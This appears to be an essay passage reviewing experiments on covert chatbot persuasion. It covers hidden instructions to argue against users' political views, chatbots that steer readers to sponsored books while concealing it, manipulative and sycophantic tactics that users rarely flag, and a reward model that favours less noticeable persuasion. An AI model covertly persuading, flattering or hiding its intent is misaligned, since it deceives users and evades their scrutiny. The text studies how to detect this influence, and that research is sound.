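Randomly assigning people to chatbots can settle whether a chatbot changed their beliefs, even if nobody complains or notices. The groups should be alike except for random variation and the chatbot they used, so a lasting difference in beliefs beyond that variation must come from the chatbot. The comparison group also shows how people would have changed anyway, which researchers can't learn from transcripts.

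Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured covert influence by building a chatbot and recruiting registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally, as it might in a chat about jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction, as did the remaining 632, who then had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

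Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month about 1 percentage point towards the chatbot's side, while the open conversation moved it 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect, −1.6 to 3.7 points, includes zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was 0.36.

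The covert arguments were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But rarity doesn't fully explain their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive an argument was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

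This is reassuring about manipulation by chatbots that push a political view their owner has chosen, but less so about chatbots that learn from approval, because they can succeed by strengthening what a person already wants to believe. The conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues also often included dozens of exchanges about the same belief.

The researchers also knew which belief to measure. The chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so they measured movement towards the side it had taken with each person. Opponents of basic income moved by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, in opposite directions. If the researchers had compared only average support for the policy, these shifts would have mostly cancelled out, leaving a difference of less than 0.01. A chatbot that confirms each user's suspicions would influence people in even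 more directions, and a company might not know which beliefs to ask about.

### Whether people notice

Participants had some awareness of the covert arguments. On a five-point scale, those who received them rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people with the unmodified chatbot did. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages.

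The average shift is too small for a company to act on one user's answer. However, the difference in suspicion between the groups was statistically clearer than the difference in opinion (2.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.9). As Carroll and colleagues warned, asking people whether a system is influencing them can prompt them to say yes. But it should prompt both groups equally, so a difference between them is still informative. All the participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might be less suspicious.

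*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested more directly whether individuals notice. In the experiment, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book that they expected to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so without any steering, readers should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot.

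| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | About 12% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | About 10% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

(The two approximate figures follow from other averages in the paper.)

When the chatbot hid its intentions, readers chose a sponsored book about twice as often as they would have by chance. But the share who reported bias was only about five percentage points higher than when the chatbot merely listed those books first. A shop that relied on customers' suspicions could easily have missed the difference. Still, 68% of the books that suspicious readers named as the chatbot's favourites were sponsored. Openly warning readers and labelling the sponsored books didn't significantly reduce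 the chatbot's influence, and 55.5% of readers still chose one.

Salvi and colleagues then tested for regret by offering each reader a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. Most of those who had kept the book therefore still wanted it after learning about the steering. This may have been reasonable, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and a reader could have liked one just as much. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of hidden influence but weaker evidence of harm.

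People might mention manipulation even less often if nobody asks about it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical dilemmas with a chatbot and then give general feedback, which is closer to how companies receive complaints. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, chatbots with a hidden aim moved people to a harmful option in about 42% of cases, against 12.8% for a neutral chatbot. Only 8% to 10% of the people who talked to the manipulative chatbots mentioned a hidden motive, which was not reliably more than the 2.5% who suspected the neutral one. In financial dilemmas, 13% to 29% mentioned one. If that difference is general, people may complain least about conversations on relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for harm.

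People may notice manipulation and still go along with it, or resist it without reporting it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used scripted manipulative tactics. Participants could flag anything suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed the chatbot's recommendation 77% of the time when it used sycophancy.

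In one group, a separate program displayed a brief warning whenever it detected a manipulative tactic. These participants followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without warnings, although they didn't flag significantly more messages. A company could test for manipulation by showing warnings to a random subset of users. This can reveal influence that hardly anyone reports, and it gives some users extra protection rather than exposing them to extra manipulation. But each group had only about 30 people, and warnings may also make people reject good advice.

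### The number of people a trial needs

Two groups never give exactly the same answers, even if they use the same chatbot. This random difference shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so halving the effect a trial must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly split, each group needs roughly

n = 4 / δ²

people, where δ is the difference between the groups as a fraction. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 10 points requires 400 people per group, which is how many Salvi and colleagues aimed for. A difference of 21 points requires about 90, and a difference of 1 point requires 40,000.

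Velez and colleagues reduced random variation by adjusting for what each person had said about basic income before the experiment. Even with that precision, reliably detecting a 1-point effect would take about 37,000 people in total, whereas 2,566 completed the study's final survey. A company with millions of users could run a trial that large, but few university researchers could.

Each trial also exposes half of its participants to the influence it is measuring, and researchers have to manipulate more people successfully to detect a subtler effect. A chatbot with a 21-point effect changes about 19 minds in an exposed group of 90, while one with a 1-point effect changes about 400 in a group of 40,000.

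That may be acceptable for opinions about basic income, but not for delusions or gambling. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people. They consider it indefensible to cause real harm in such experiments. They measured changes of opinion and small commitments, some of them financial, then explained the manipulation and quizzed participants to check that they had understood.

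A company that already plans to release an update can withhold it from a random group, which exposes fewer people than a full release would. To detect harm, it has to compare the two groups on something other than user approval, which looked good in OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update.

Auditing the chatbot's replies doesn't require a group of people who have been exposed to it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could send it the same questions repeatedly and watch for a new slant. This would reveal an attempt to persuade, but not whether it worked. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

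A frozen judge may also favour the attempts that are harder to notice. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages that had led to covert arguments and generated new replies with the openly persuasive instruction. A publicly available reward model scored the covert reply higher 67% of the time. They didn't compare these replies with those of a chatbot given no instruction to persuade, so the result doesn't show that training against this reward model would teach a chatbot to manipulate people. But such training would probably teach a chatbot that already argued with its users to do it less openly.
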